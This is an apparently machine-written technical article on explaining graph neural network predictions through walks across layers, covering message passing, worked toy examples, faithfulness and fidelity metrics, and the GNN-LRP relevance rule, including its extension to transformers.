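# Explaining graph neural network predictions by paths across layers, and the cost of doing so on modern language models

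## What is a path through a graph neural network, and why explain a prediction with one?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them, such as atoms and bonds in a molecule, people and their contacts in a population, or words and the grammatical relations between them in a sentence. The network describes each node with a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer updates that vector using the vectors of the node's neighbours. The prediction can be about the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations or a review is favourable, or about a single node, such as whether a person will catch an infection.

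Explaining such a prediction means finding out which parts of the graph the network used, and how. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for wanting explanations. People can learn about a subject from a successful model, and they can check that the model uses the graph as its makers intended rather than relying on some accident of the data. Information in a GNN travels along edges, one step per layer, so an explanation can be a route. For example, "not" changed the verdict because its information reached "good" and went from there to the output. Liu, Feng and Hu, in *Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks*, count this as an advantage of GNNs over other deep networks. They add that a GNN does not itself show which routes mattered most. Its intermediate vectors are as hard to interpret as those of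 any deep network, so a separate method has to find the routes afterwards.

### Message passing

*Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) breaks a GNN layer into three steps. The vector of node i is h(i) before the layer and h′(i) after it.

- Message: every neighbour j of node i sends m(j→i) = ψ(h(i), h(j)).
- Aggregation: node i combines all the messages that reach it into one vector, m(i).
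- Update: the new vector is h′(i) = φ(h(i), m(i)).

The functions ψ and φ are small neural networks with learned weights. Aggregation is usually a sum, a mean or a maximum, because a node's neighbours have no natural order and these operations give the same result in any order. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) also gives the message function the type of relation between the two nodes, so that a verb can receive a different message from its subject than from its object. Many GNNs also give each node a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself, which carries the node's own information into the next layer.

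After one layer, a node's vector reflects its immediate neighbours. After two, it also reflects their neighbours, because the second layer's messages are computed from vectors that the first layer has already updated. After L layers, it can reflect any node up to L steps away, but none further. A readout then turns the final vectors into a prediction. It applies a classifier to a single node's vector if the prediction is about that node, or first pools the vectors of all the nodes if the prediction is about the whole graph.

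You can follow this by hand on a graph with three nodes, the words "very", "good" and "not". One edge joins "good" to "very", another joins "good" to "not", and every node has a self-loop. In this simplified network, each node holds a single number, a message is a copy of the sender's number, aggregation is a sum, and the update leaves that sum unchanged. The invented starting values are 1 for "very", 4 for "good" and −2 for "not". After one layer, "very" holds 1 + 4 = 5, "good" holds 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, and "not" holds 4 − 2 = 2. After the second layer, "good" holds 5 + 3 + 2 = 10.

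### Unrolling the layers

The looping exchange of messages can be drawn as an ordinary layered network. The three words appear in columns from left to right, one column for the input and one for each layer, and every edge runs from one column to the next. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) draw this picture in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* for a three-node graph with self-loops and two layers. With two layers, the drawing for the three words has nine node positions and fourteen connections, seven per layer. Because the edges of the input graph recur in every layer, Schnake and colleagues treat the graph as part of the network's wiring. An explanation based only on the input node vectors leaves that wiring out.

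A walk is one route through the unrolled network. It names one node per column, from input to output, and an edge must join each node to the next. With L layers a walk therefore has L + 1 nodes. It may revisit a node, or stay on one by way of a self-loop. Seven walks end at "good" after two layers:

| Walk (input, layer 1, layer 2) | Starting value | Path in the input graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| very, very, good | 1 | very → good |
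| very, good, good | 1 | very → good |
| good, very, good | 4 | good → very → good |
| good, good, good | 4 | good |
| good, not, good | 4 | good → not → good |
| not, good, good | −2 | not → good |
| not, not, good | −2 | not → good |

The starting values add up to 10, the number that message passing produced. So the output at "good" is a sum over walks, and each walk contributes a share. These shares are easy to read off only because the toy network just adds. Real layers multiply by trained weights and apply nonlinear functions, so an explanation method needs rules for dividing the output among the walks. The share a walk receives is its relevance. Real node vectors also hold many numbers, so one walk between nodes includes many finer routes between individual neurons.

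The last column of the table lists paths. A path is a route through the input graph that omits the layers in which information stayed at the same node. The seven walks here give only five paths, because information can move from "very" to "good" in the first layer and stay there, or stay at "very" in the first layer and move in the second, and both walks give the path "very → good". Terminology varies. Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) call a walk a message flow in *FlowX*, and graph theorists often reserve "path" for a route that never visits a node twice, which would exclude "good → very → good".

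Counting walks needs only the adjacency matrix A, the table with a 1 wherever an edge leads from the row's node to the column's node and a 0 elsewhere. In the order "very", "good", "not", its rows are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Multiply A by itself, and the entry in row i and column j of the product gains 1 for every middle node that has an edge from i and an edge to j. That is the number of two-step walks from i to j. The same argument, repeated, shows that the entries of Aᴸ count walks of L steps, so that

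number of walks with L layers = sum of all entries of Aᴸ.

For the three words, A² has the rows (2, 2, 1), (2, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 2). Its entries sum to 17, the total number of walks, and the column for "good" sums to 7, the number that end at that word. A prediction about the whole phrase can depend on all 17 walks, but a prediction read from "good" alone can depend only on those 7. With three layers there are 41 walks, and with four there are 99. Each further layer multiplies the number by about 2.4, even in a graph this small, and on larger graphs scoring every walk soon takes too much computation. Many GNNs put fractional weights in the matrix where the example has ones, but the number of walks stays the same because it depends only on which entries are zero.

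### What a node, an edge, a subgraph and a walk can each show

Most explanation methods do not score walks. In *Interpretability Methods for Graph Neural Networks*, Khan and Mobaraki cover 19 methods and sort them by whether the explanation consists of nodes, edges or subgraphs. The only one they describe as scoring walks is GNN-LRP, by Schnake and colleagues. Scoring walks takes more computation, which needs a justification, and the three-word graph shows what information is lost by scoring the simpler units instead.

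Adding up the table by starting word gives node scores of 2 for "very", 12 for "good" and −4 for "not". Only 4 of the 12 come from the walk that stays on "good" throughout. The other 8 come from walks that leave for "very" or "not" and return, and cutting those edges would remove them. The score of 12 does not separate these two contributions. Schnake and colleagues object more generally that a node score does not show whether the node is important by itself or through its connections, and that it may reflect only the node's role in the first layer. Adding up the scores of all walks that start at a node gives its node score, but the walk scores cannot be recovered from that sum.

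An edge score shows that a connection mattered, but a single score for the whole network merges the layers. The edge from "very" to "good", for example, is used in layer 1 on one walk and in layer 2 on another. Scoring each edge separately in every layer fixes this, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues set out to learn which edges a GNN relies on and at which layer. These scores still don't show how the edges join into paths. Gui and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical traffic jam at a road junction, where edge scores mark two roads in and two roads out. A planner who wants to build an overpass needs to know which exit the cars from the first road take, and the scores are consistent with either. The word graph has the same problem. Three connections enter "good" in layer 1 and three leave it in layer 2, which makes nine walks with "good" in the middle, and six edge scores cannot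 in general determine nine walk scores.

Subgraph scores measure what several nodes contribute together. In a molecule that Xiong and colleagues analyse, a nitrogen dioxide group attached to a ring of carbon atoms is a strong sign that the substance causes mutations. The effect belongs to the combination, but single-atom scores have to credit each atom separately. Xiong and colleagues define a subgraph's relevance as the summed relevance of all walks that stay inside it. In the word graph, eight of the 17 walks stay within "good" and "not". One stays on "good", one stays on "not", and the other six cross between the two words and make up their joint contribution. The sum of those six does not show in which direction the information moved, or at which layer.

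A walk records the order of the nodes and the layer of each step. This helps most when the thing being explained is itself a chain, such as the spread of an infection. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) trained a four-layer GNN on simulated epidemics in populations of 1,000 people to predict who would be infected after four time steps. In the example they show, three chains of contagion could have reached one person, and the three walks with the highest relevance were those three chains. Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, scored other nodes and edges highest. Even if it had ranked the right ones highest, the reader would still have had to work out how they formed chains. This is only one example, from a problem that suits walks very well, and for the molecule, a subgraph may be all a chemist wants.

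Walks also have limitations. No two-layer walk that ends at "good" visits all three words; the shortest ones that do, such as "not → good → very → good", need three layers. If "not" and "very" jointly affect "good" because their messages arrive in the same layer, no single walk contains both messages, and their joint effect is spread over the scores of several walks. As Gui and colleagues point out, an experimenter also can't delete a single walk and observe how the output changes. The experimenter can delete an edge in a particular layer, but this removes every walk through that edge. For example, removing the layer-1 message from "very" to "good" removes three of the 17 walks.

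Whether paths help people understand a model better is a separate question. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call paths one of the most natural ways to present a GNN's reasoning to users, but they adopt this as a requirement for their method without testing it. Khan and Mobaraki still list evaluation with human users as future work.

### From graphs of words to transformers

Researchers in language processing took up GNNs because they already had graphs. Parsers produce syntax trees, coreference systems link expressions that refer to the same thing, and knowledge bases store facts as entities and relations. A GNN can take any of these as its input graph, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite uses in question answering, relation extraction, summarisation and machine translation. The edges shorten the distance between related words, so a coreference link lets "she" in the third paragraph receive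 a message from a name in the first within one layer. The recurrent networks of the time processed one word after another and, as Joshi notes, handled long inputs poorly. The edges also make paths easy to read, since each step in a path over a syntax tree is a named grammatical relation.

The layers of a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, follow the same three steps, although the transformer receives no such graph. Each token (a word or a piece of one) receives a message from every token in the text, including itself. The message from token j to token i is w(i, j) · V h(j), where V is a trained matrix and w(i, j) is the attention weight. The layer computes this weight by comparing the two tokens, and scales it so that the weights for token i add up to 1. The layer then sums the messages to token i, and a small feed-forward network updates the result. Joshi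 concludes that a transformer is a GNN on a fully connected graph of tokens. *X-LogSMask* (2026) proves the same correspondence for the standard encoder layer, and *Centered Self-Attention Layers* (2023) treats the matrix of attention weights as a normalised adjacency matrix.

Walks are defined the same way over tokens, with one token per layer from input to output. When every token neighbours every other, all entries of A are 1, and M tokens and L layers give M^(L+1) walks. The three words would then have 27 walks after two layers instead of 17, including some that go straight from "not" to "very". Models that generate text from left to right let a token receive messages only from itself and earlier tokens, which removes edges from the graph. For "not very good", in that order, 10 walks remain, and 6 of them end at "good".

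In a transformer, an edge between two tokens has no predefined meaning, so a path shows that information moved from one token to the other but not how they are related. The edge weights are also no longer part of the input. The model computes them for each text, in every layer, from the same token vectors that the messages carry. An explanation that follows only the messages therefore treats the weights as fixed and leaves out the tokens' influence on them.

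## What should a path explanation satisfy, and how is that tested?

Schlichtkrull and colleagues set three requirements for a method that explains GNNs in language processing. It should identify relevant paths in the input graph, run in acceptable time and memory on modern GNN-based language models, and be as faithful as possible to how the model reached its prediction. These aims conflict, and methods for finding paths differ largely in which one they compromise on.

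### Why the three requirements conflict

Schlichtkrull and colleagues find paths natural for readers. They also have a practical reason to keep or drop each edge rather than give it a graded score, because with graded scores the ranking of paths can depend on how you combine them. Suppose the two edges of one path score 0.9 and 0.2, and the two edges of another both score 0.5. The first path ranks higher if you add the scores (1.1 against 1.0) but lower if you multiply them (0.18 against 0.25).

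They ask for tractability because realistic models are large; the question-answering model they analyse has thousands of edges per example. They ask for faithfulness because people use explanations to learn what linguistic information a model relies on, find harmful biases and trace errors. A convincing but wrong path would mislead people in all these tasks.

Exhaustive deletion, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues call erasure search, shows the conflict most clearly. It searches for the largest set of edges that can be deleted without changing the prediction. The remaining edges, which join into paths, are the explanation. Because the other edges are deleted, no information from them enters the repeated prediction. Attention weights and scores passed backwards through the network don't guarantee this, because the output may still depend on an edge with a low score.

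But the search has to consider combinations of edges. The three-word graph with two layers has 14 edges, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sets of edges to delete. A single layer with 1,000 edges has about 10³⁰¹. Deleting one edge at a time takes less computation, though Schlichtkrull and colleagues still find it takes too much. It also makes edges look unimportant when two of them carry the same information, because deleting either one alone changes nothing.

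They therefore conclude that erasure search meets the requirements for paths and faithfulness but not tractability. Later in the paper they qualify their judgment on faithfulness because of hindsight bias. The search may keep only a small set of edges that happens to reproduce the answer, even though the model used more.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Schlichtkrull and colleagues take the term "faithful" from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Jacovi and Goldberg call an interpretation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a negative review containing "not good", the path "not → good" convinces nearly everyone, but it would be unfaithful if the network had ignored both words and reacted to the length of the review. Jacovi and Goldberg also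 treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which fits the wording "as faithful as possible".

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, give a definition that one can turn into a measurement. Split the input graph into the explanation R and everything else, C. The explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to C alters the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change to R does. It is strictly faithful if it is both. Practical measures replace these absolute conditions with averages:

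- Suf(R) = average change in the output over a chosen set of changes to C
- Nec(R) = average change in the output over a chosen set of changes to R

A good explanation has a low Suf and a high Nec. Azzolin and colleagues rescale these to a = exp(−Suf) and b = 1 − exp(−Nec), so that higher is better for both, and then take their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. For 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5.

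The same paper proves that a perfectly faithful explanation can be uninformative. In an injective GNN, which never gives the same vector to two different neighbourhoods, the only strictly faithful explanation of a prediction about a node is everything within L steps of it, where L is the number of layers. For a prediction about a whole graph, it is the whole graph. These explanations would be the same whatever weights the network had learned, so they contain no information about what it learned. The result depends on counting every change in the output, however small, so a much smaller explanation can still score well on a graded measure. But a short list of paths will usually omit something the network used.

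### Other desirable properties

Researchers also ask for several other properties, but none is enough by itself because a useless explanation could easily have any one of them.

| Property | Requirement | A useless explanation that meets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservation | The relevance scores of all walks add up to the model's output | The entire output assigned to one walk, picked at random |
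| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same explanation | The same arbitrary scores for every network |
| Sparsity | The explanation contains few of the graph's edges | One edge, picked at random |
| Stability | The explanation hardly changes with the random seed or with small changes to the input | The first edge in the file, every time |
| Validity | Given only the explanation, the model still predicts the same class | The whole graph |

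Conservation applies to methods that divide the output among walks, as in the toy network, where the shares of the seven walks added up to 10. It does not apply to masks, because they specify how much of each message to keep and do not divide up the output.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues care about implementation invariance because language models often place a large decoder on top of the GNN. They give an example of a one-layer GNN followed by a small network, written in two ways that always produce the same output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards by fixed sharing rules, scores the same edge differently in each version, and they consider this a weakness. Arguably, though, a reader who wants the route through the actual layers should expect a different answer when the layers differ. How serious the objection is depends on whether the explanation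 is supposed to describe the function the model computes or the steps it takes to compute it.

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) defines sparsity as 1 − |S|/|E|, where |S| is the number of edges in the explanation and |E| the number in the graph, so small explanations have high sparsity. Some work that *BAGEL* (2022) cites instead uses the fraction of features selected, which is low for small explanations.

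"Stability" also has more than one meaning. Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained their explainer with five random seeds and measured how closely the runs agreed on which messages to keep, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.65 for question answering and 0.74 and 0.79 for two semantic role labeling models. *Zorro* (2021), which requires validity, sparsity and stability together, measures stability by RDT-Fidelity, the explanation's expected score over all possible values of the features outside it. An explanation can have high validity and low stability in this sense, because the prediction may stay the same under one way of blanking out the rest of the input but change under others.

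### Testing by deletion

Most evaluations of GNN explanations measure sufficiency and necessity by deleting parts of the graph. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, define the two usual scores, called fidelity plus and fidelity minus. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the full graph and record the probability of the class in question.
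2. Delete the explanation from the graph, run the model again and record how far the probability falls. This is Fid+, and a large value means that the explanation was necessary.
3. Return to the full graph, keep only the explanation, run the model and record the fall again. This is Fid−, and a value near zero means that the explanation was sufficient.
4. Average each score over many graphs.

The names are not standard. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives the formulas with the plus and minus the other way round.

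As an example, we use the three-word network and its output at "good" instead of a probability. That output was 10 on the full graph. We treat each edge between two words in turn as the explanation and leave the self-loops unchanged.

| Explanation | Output without it | Fid+ | Output with only it | Fid− |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very – good | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| not – good | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

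The edge to "very" gets a perfect score for sufficiency, and the edge to "not" looks entirely irrelevant. But three of the seven walks pass through "not", and their relevances of 4, −2 and −2 cancel. Removing the word's edges leaves the output at 10, whereas keeping the edges and setting the word's starting value to 0 raises the output to 14.

The same discrepancy occurs in published comparisons. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* points out that the fidelity figures reported for SubgraphX, a method that searches for important subgraphs, came from setting node features to zero, which still let the edges of those nodes pass messages. The paper's own experiments blocked the messages instead. Zeroing also favours nodes and edges whose values were far from zero to begin with, as *GInX-Eval* (2023) mentions.

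In the toy network, walk scores predict both outcomes. The relevances of the walks through the edge to "not" add up to 0, which is the change in the output when you delete the edge. The relevances of the walks that start at "not" add up to −4, and removing those walks raises the output by 4. This suggests testing whether scores predict the size of a change, instead of whether deleting an important part makes a large difference. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two such measures. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and observed changes, and faithfulness correlation is the correlation between them when random sets of features are deleted. The prediction is exact in the toy network because the layers only add, but it would be approximate at best in a real GNN.

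### Node-flipping

Deletion tests need a cut-off between what is in the explanation and what isn't. Node-flipping avoids this cut-off by using the whole ranking. The experimenter removes nodes one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and plots the output after each step. A good ranking makes the curve drop quickly, so a smaller area under it is better. The experimenter can also start with an empty graph and add nodes in the same order. The curve should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better. Shanklin and colleagues include versions of both tests that work for any kind of feature.

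In the word graph, the test starts with "good", since the prediction is read there, and the output is 4. Adding "very" raises the output to 10, and then adding "not" leaves it at 10, for an average of 8. If "not" is added before "very", the outputs are 4, 4 and 10, and the average is 6. The test therefore gives a higher score to the ranking that puts "very" before "not".

To use the node-flipping test on walks, an experimenter must first convert walk scores into scores for nodes or sets of nodes, for example by adding up the scores of all walks that stay within a set. These sums discard the order and layer of the steps, so two methods that place the same step in different layers can get identical curves. Good results are therefore evidence that a method finds the right nodes, but not that it finds the right order or layers.

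### Comparison with a planted pattern

Another approach is to build a task whose correct explanation is known. The experimenter generates graphs, inserts a small pattern (a motif) into some of them, and makes the label depend on the motif. A GNN learns to predict the labels, and the explanation should mark the edges of the motif. Precision is the share of marked edges that belong to the motif, and recall is the share of the motif's edges that are marked. An alternative measure is the edit distance, the number of edges that have to change to turn the explanation into the motif.

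The experimenter knows what determines the label, but not which parts of the graph the network uses. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examines a common benchmark in which the motif is a house, a square with a triangle on top. The house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so does the square alone or the triangle alone. Suppose a network has learned to detect only the triangle. An explainer that correctly marks just the triangle gets a recall of 50%, because it marks three of the house's six edges, while one that wrongly marks the whole house gets 100%. The paper proposes searching for the most compact motif that leads the trained network to the correct prediction, and using that motif as the ground truth.

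*Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) notes that a network may also rely on something that merely accompanies the motif. The task can be designed to make this less likely. For example, Schlichtkrull and colleagues use a counting task that requires the network to account for every edge of two given colours. Even then, researchers usually compare the explanation with an unordered set of edges. Simulated epidemics like those of Xiong and colleagues are better suited to testing walks, because the experimenter knows which chains of contact could have carried the infection.

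### Deleted graphs and the training data

Deletion tests assume that the model still behaves sensibly on the remaining graph, but often it doesn't. Zheng and colleagues give the example of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The group of atoms that counts as the explanation has only two edges, and the training data contained no two-edge molecules. If the network's prediction changes, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar input. *GInX-Eval*, citing Faber and colleagues, describes this risk as larger for graphs than for other data because graphs are discrete, with each edge either present or absent.

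Schlichtkrull and colleagues observed something similar in GNNs trained on nodes with many neighbours, which can become unstable when most of those neighbours are missing. Their method replaces each deleted message with a learned vector. The sufficiency test is especially difficult for paths, because keeping only the path leaves a chain of nodes that looks little like the full syntax tree of a sentence. Sometimes the test makes no sense, as in *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark on cascading failures in power grids. The explanation there consists of the lines that tripped, which are not a power grid on their own, so the benchmark uses only the necessity test.

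Zheng and colleagues fix this by deleting fewer edges at a time. For Fid+, they delete each edge of the explanation with a small probability. For Fid−, they keep the whole explanation and delete each of the other edges with a small probability. In their experiments, this probability was 10%, and they averaged over 50 random deletions. To test the measures, they took the true motif and made it gradually worse by removing some of its edges and adding others. If the measures work, Fid+ should fall steadily as the edit distance from the motif grows (a rank correlation of −1), and Fid− should rise steadily (+1).

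On MUTAG, with a standard graph convolutional network, the original Fid+ had a correlation of −0.19 and the original Fid− had a correlation of −0.28, which has the wrong sign. The repaired versions reached −1.00 and 1.00, and they came within 0.01 of the ideal values in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network. In the eighth, both the original and repaired measures gave better scores to worse explanations, which Zheng and colleagues tentatively attribute to the network generalising poorly on that task. The original measures did much better on MUTAG with the other network, where their correlations were −1.00 and 0.89. All of these results treat the planted motif as the correct explanation, although it is uncertain whether the network uses the motif.

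*GInX-Eval* instead fine-tunes the network on graphs with parts removed, so that such graphs are no longer outside its training distribution. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the test no longer runs on the same network that was explained.

Explanation size is still a problem when less is deleted. An explanation that consists of the entire graph gets the best possible original fidelity scores. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) identifies the same problem in explanations padded with redundant edges. Researchers usually guard against this by comparing explanations of equal size. In *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021), for instance, all nine methods select the top 25% of features or edges.

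Azzolin and colleagues show that Fid+, even in its repaired form, doesn't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant edges. In a one-layer GNN applied to a line of nodes, the only edge that can affect the prediction for an end node is the one to its neighbour. Deleting that edge alone therefore has exactly the same effect as deleting the whole line. Deleting edges at random doesn't help, because the relevant edge is deleted with the same probability however many irrelevant edges the explanation includes.

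The proposed test deletes a fixed number of edges from the explanation, set by the average size of the graphs in the dataset. If only one edge is relevant and the test deletes one edge at random, it deletes the relevant edge half the time from an explanation of two edges, and once in 200 times from an explanation of 200. On a benchmark of planted motifs, enlarging the explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% improved the repaired Fid+ slightly, from 18 to 21, and lowered the new measure from 54 to 34.

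### Do the metrics agree?

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of sufficiency, necessity (which they call comprehensiveness) and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Redundant evidence is enough to cause this. Suppose a review contains "good", "great" and "very", and an invented model gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive. Without "very" the probability is 0.8, and without both "good" and "great" it is 0.1. The word "good" alone gives 0.8, but deleting it leaves the probability at 0.9. The word "very" alone gives only 0.1, but deleting it lowers the probability to 0.8. So sufficiency ranks "good" as the better explanation, while necessity ranks "very" higher.

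*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves a related result for GNNs. On some tasks, the smallest subgraph that identifies the class has a faithfulness of zero. Suppose a graph belongs to a class if it contains a red edge. If it contains two, either edge alone is sufficient but not necessary, so faithfulness, the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, is zero. This matters for path explanations because people want them to be short.

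Azzolin and colleagues find that faithfulness scores also depend on which changes the test allows. In theory, this choice can move a score across its entire range. The effect was much smaller in their experiment with three GNNs that produce their own explanations. One type of change gave sufficiency scores of 81, 78 and 65, and another gave 82, 84 and 73. The top two GNNs swapped places, though the gaps between them were about as large as the variation across random seeds, and the third stayed last. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the permitted changes.

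By contrast, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports that a combined score for necessity and sufficiency correlated strongly with agreement with the planted truth on three datasets. A test may still separate a good explanation method from a bad one even if it is poor at grading small differences between damaged explanations, as in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues.

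Some researchers have tried to test the metrics. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Measuring this requires pairs for which the right order is known. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) creates such pairs by damaging explanations, either by adding noise or by shuffling their values. Faithfulness correlation recovered the right order in 94% to nearly 100% of cases. Infidelity mostly measured magnitude, which shuffling doesn't change. A metric that ranks a shuffled explanation above the original would be no use for graphs either, although this work isn't specific to them.

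*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows a more serious failure, in which GNNs that produce an explanation along with each prediction can predict optimally while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label. Most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect this. These explanations can arise naturally, and an attacker can also plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. The paper introduces a metric that reliably marks them as unfaithful.

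Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single metric suits every purpose and that the choice should depend on what a reader takes the explanation to mean. Deleting words is a reasonable test for a list of important words. Deleting edges from the input graph is not enough to test a path, because it removes each edge from every layer at once and so cannot check the order of the steps or the layers in which they occur. Schlichtkrull and colleagues roughly checked the layers by switching off one layer of a model at a time and comparing the loss of accuracy with the importance each explainer had assigned to that layer. A full test of a path would have to do the same for individual messages.

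## How is relevance assigned to a single walk?

GNN-LRP, the walk-scoring method of Schnake and colleagues, works backwards from the output, dividing each node's relevance at each layer among the nodes that sent it messages, roughly in proportion to what each message contributed. Following one sender per layer down to the input gives the relevance of one walk. The method needs only the trained network and the graph, with no further training or optimisation. Its sharing rule comes from LRP, an earlier method for ordinary deep networks. Schnake and colleagues extend it to walks using a Taylor expansion, which also shows when such a decomposition is exact.

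### Edges multiply across layers

The graph enters a GNN's computation once per layer, so a message that crosses two edges in succession is scaled by both edge weights. Take the three-word network again, with "good" now starting at 3, "very" at 1 and "not" at −2. Let s be the weight of every self-loop, v the weight of the edge between "very" and "good", and n the weight of the edge between "not" and "good". After two layers, the output at "good" is

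3s² + 2sv + 3v² − 4sn + 3n²

When all weights are 1, this equals 7. Every term contains a product of two edge weights. The term 3v² comes from the walk from "good" to "very" and back, and 2sv comes from the two walks that bring the value of "very" to "good", each using one self-loop.

A first-order analysis multiplies each weight by the slope of the output with respect to that weight. This gives 4 for s, 8 for v and 2 for n. The total is 14, twice the output, because each walk is counted once for each of its two edges. The 8 for v combines 6 from the round trip with 2 from walks that also need a self-loop, and a reader can't separate the two from the score alone.

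Schnake and colleagues therefore use a higher-order Taylor expansion. A Taylor expansion rewrites a function around a reference point, using its slopes for the first-order terms, its curvatures for the second-order terms, and so on. For a GNN with L layers they take the terms of order L, each of which belongs to a bag of L edges, meaning a collection without an order in which an edge may occur more than once. The relevance of a bag B is

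R(B) = (1/α!) · (∂ᴸf / ∂λ₁ … ∂λ_L) · λ₁ · … · λ_L

Here f is the output and λ₁ to λ_L are the weights of the edges in the bag. The factor α! corrects for repeated edges and is the product of the factorials of the number of times each edge occurs. For the bag that contains v twice, the second derivative of the output is 6 and α! is 2, so the relevance is 3. The five bags in the formula above have relevances of 3, 2, 3, −4 and 3, which add up to 7.

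### When the expansion is exact

Schnake and colleagues prove that this Taylor expansion, unlike most, leaves no remainder if the update and readout functions are piecewise linear and positively homogeneous. Piecewise linear functions consist of straight pieces, and positively homogeneous functions double their output when their input doubles. ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, meets both conditions, as do sums, averages and maxima.

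The proof's reference point is the same graph with every edge weight multiplied by a small factor t, which then goes to zero. Without bias terms (constants that a neuron adds to its input), shrinking all the weights together never changes the sign of a neuron's input. The same ReLUs therefore stay active as t shrinks, and along that line the output is a polynomial whose terms all contain exactly L edge weights. Derivatives of order below L shrink to zero with t, and those of order above L are zero because they exceed the polynomial's degree. The remaining terms, those of order L, add up to the output.

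The ReLUs affect the result because they determine which polynomial applies. In the three-word network, the values after the first layer are all positive (4, 2 and 1), so a ReLU there would change nothing. If "not" started at −3.5, its value after one layer would be −0.5, and a ReLU would set this to zero. Both walks with "not" in the middle would then score zero, and the scores of the other five would add up to the new output of 4.5.

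Trained networks often don't meet the conditions. For example, a bias of −1 in the first layer reaches the output across one edge instead of two, so it belongs to no two-edge bag. Sometimes the experimenter can choose an output that fits the conditions better. For a sentiment classifier, Schnake and colleagues explain the difference between the "positive" and "negative" scores before the network turns them into probabilities. For a network that predicts the strength of a molecule's dipole moment, the output is a vector's length, which is not piecewise linear. They replace it with the vector's component along its own predicted direction, which has the same value and is linear in the vector.

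A bag still omits the order of the steps. In a three-layer version of the word network, the walks "good, very, good, good" and "good, good, very, good" use the same three edges, so they belong to the same bag. Each walk has its own score, and the scores of all the walks in a bag add up to the bag's relevance.

### One layer at a time

Computing high-order derivatives of a neural network directly is hard and scales badly. Schnake and colleagues avoid this by giving each layer its own copy of the edge weights. The output is then linear in each copy, at least within one linear piece, and a chain of first-order derivatives replaces the single derivative of order L.

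In the word network, the output is 4v₂ + 2s₂ + n₂ as a function of the second layer's edges. The slopes 4, 2 and 1 are the values of "very", "good" and "not" after the first layer. Multiplying each edge's slope by the edge's weight assigns 4 to the edge from "very". That 4 equals 3v₁ + s₁, a function of the first layer's edges, so repeating the step assigns 3 to the walk "good, very, good" and 1 to "very, very, good".

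Schnake and colleagues call this procedure GNN-GI, for gradient × input, and use it as a baseline. They prove that its walk scores add up to the bag scores of the Taylor expansion. In practice, biases break conservation, so part of the prediction may go unexplained. In deep networks the gradient also becomes erratic, an effect known as shattering, which makes the scores noisy.

### The LRP rule for a graph convolution

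GNN-LRP keeps the nesting but replaces each gradient step with an LRP step. The details depend on the architecture. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a node adds up its neighbours' vectors, each scaled by an edge weight, multiplies the sum by a trained matrix and applies a ReLU. For a step from node J in one layer to node K in the next, the rule is

R(j, K, …) = Σₖ [λ(J,K) · h(j) · ŵ(j,k) / p(k)] · R(k, …)

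p(k) = the sum of λ(J′,K) · h(j′) · ŵ(j′,k) over every node J′ that sends to K and every neuron j′ in it

ŵ(j,k) = w(j,k) + γ · max(0, w(j,k))

The symbols have these meanings:

- j and k are neurons, the single numbers that make up the vectors of J and K.
- λ(J,K) is the weight of the edge from J to K.
- h(j) is the value of neuron j on this input, and w(j,k) is the trained weight from j to k.
- R(k, …) is the relevance that has already reached neuron k, and the dots stand for the later nodes of the walk.
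- γ (gamma) is a number, zero or larger, that the user chooses.

The fraction in brackets is neuron j's share of the total input to neuron k. For each k these shares add up to 1, so each step conserves total relevance, and the scores of all walks add up to the output. The sum over k covers only the neurons of node K. Ordinary LRP would also add the relevance arriving from every other node in that layer, which would merge the walks.

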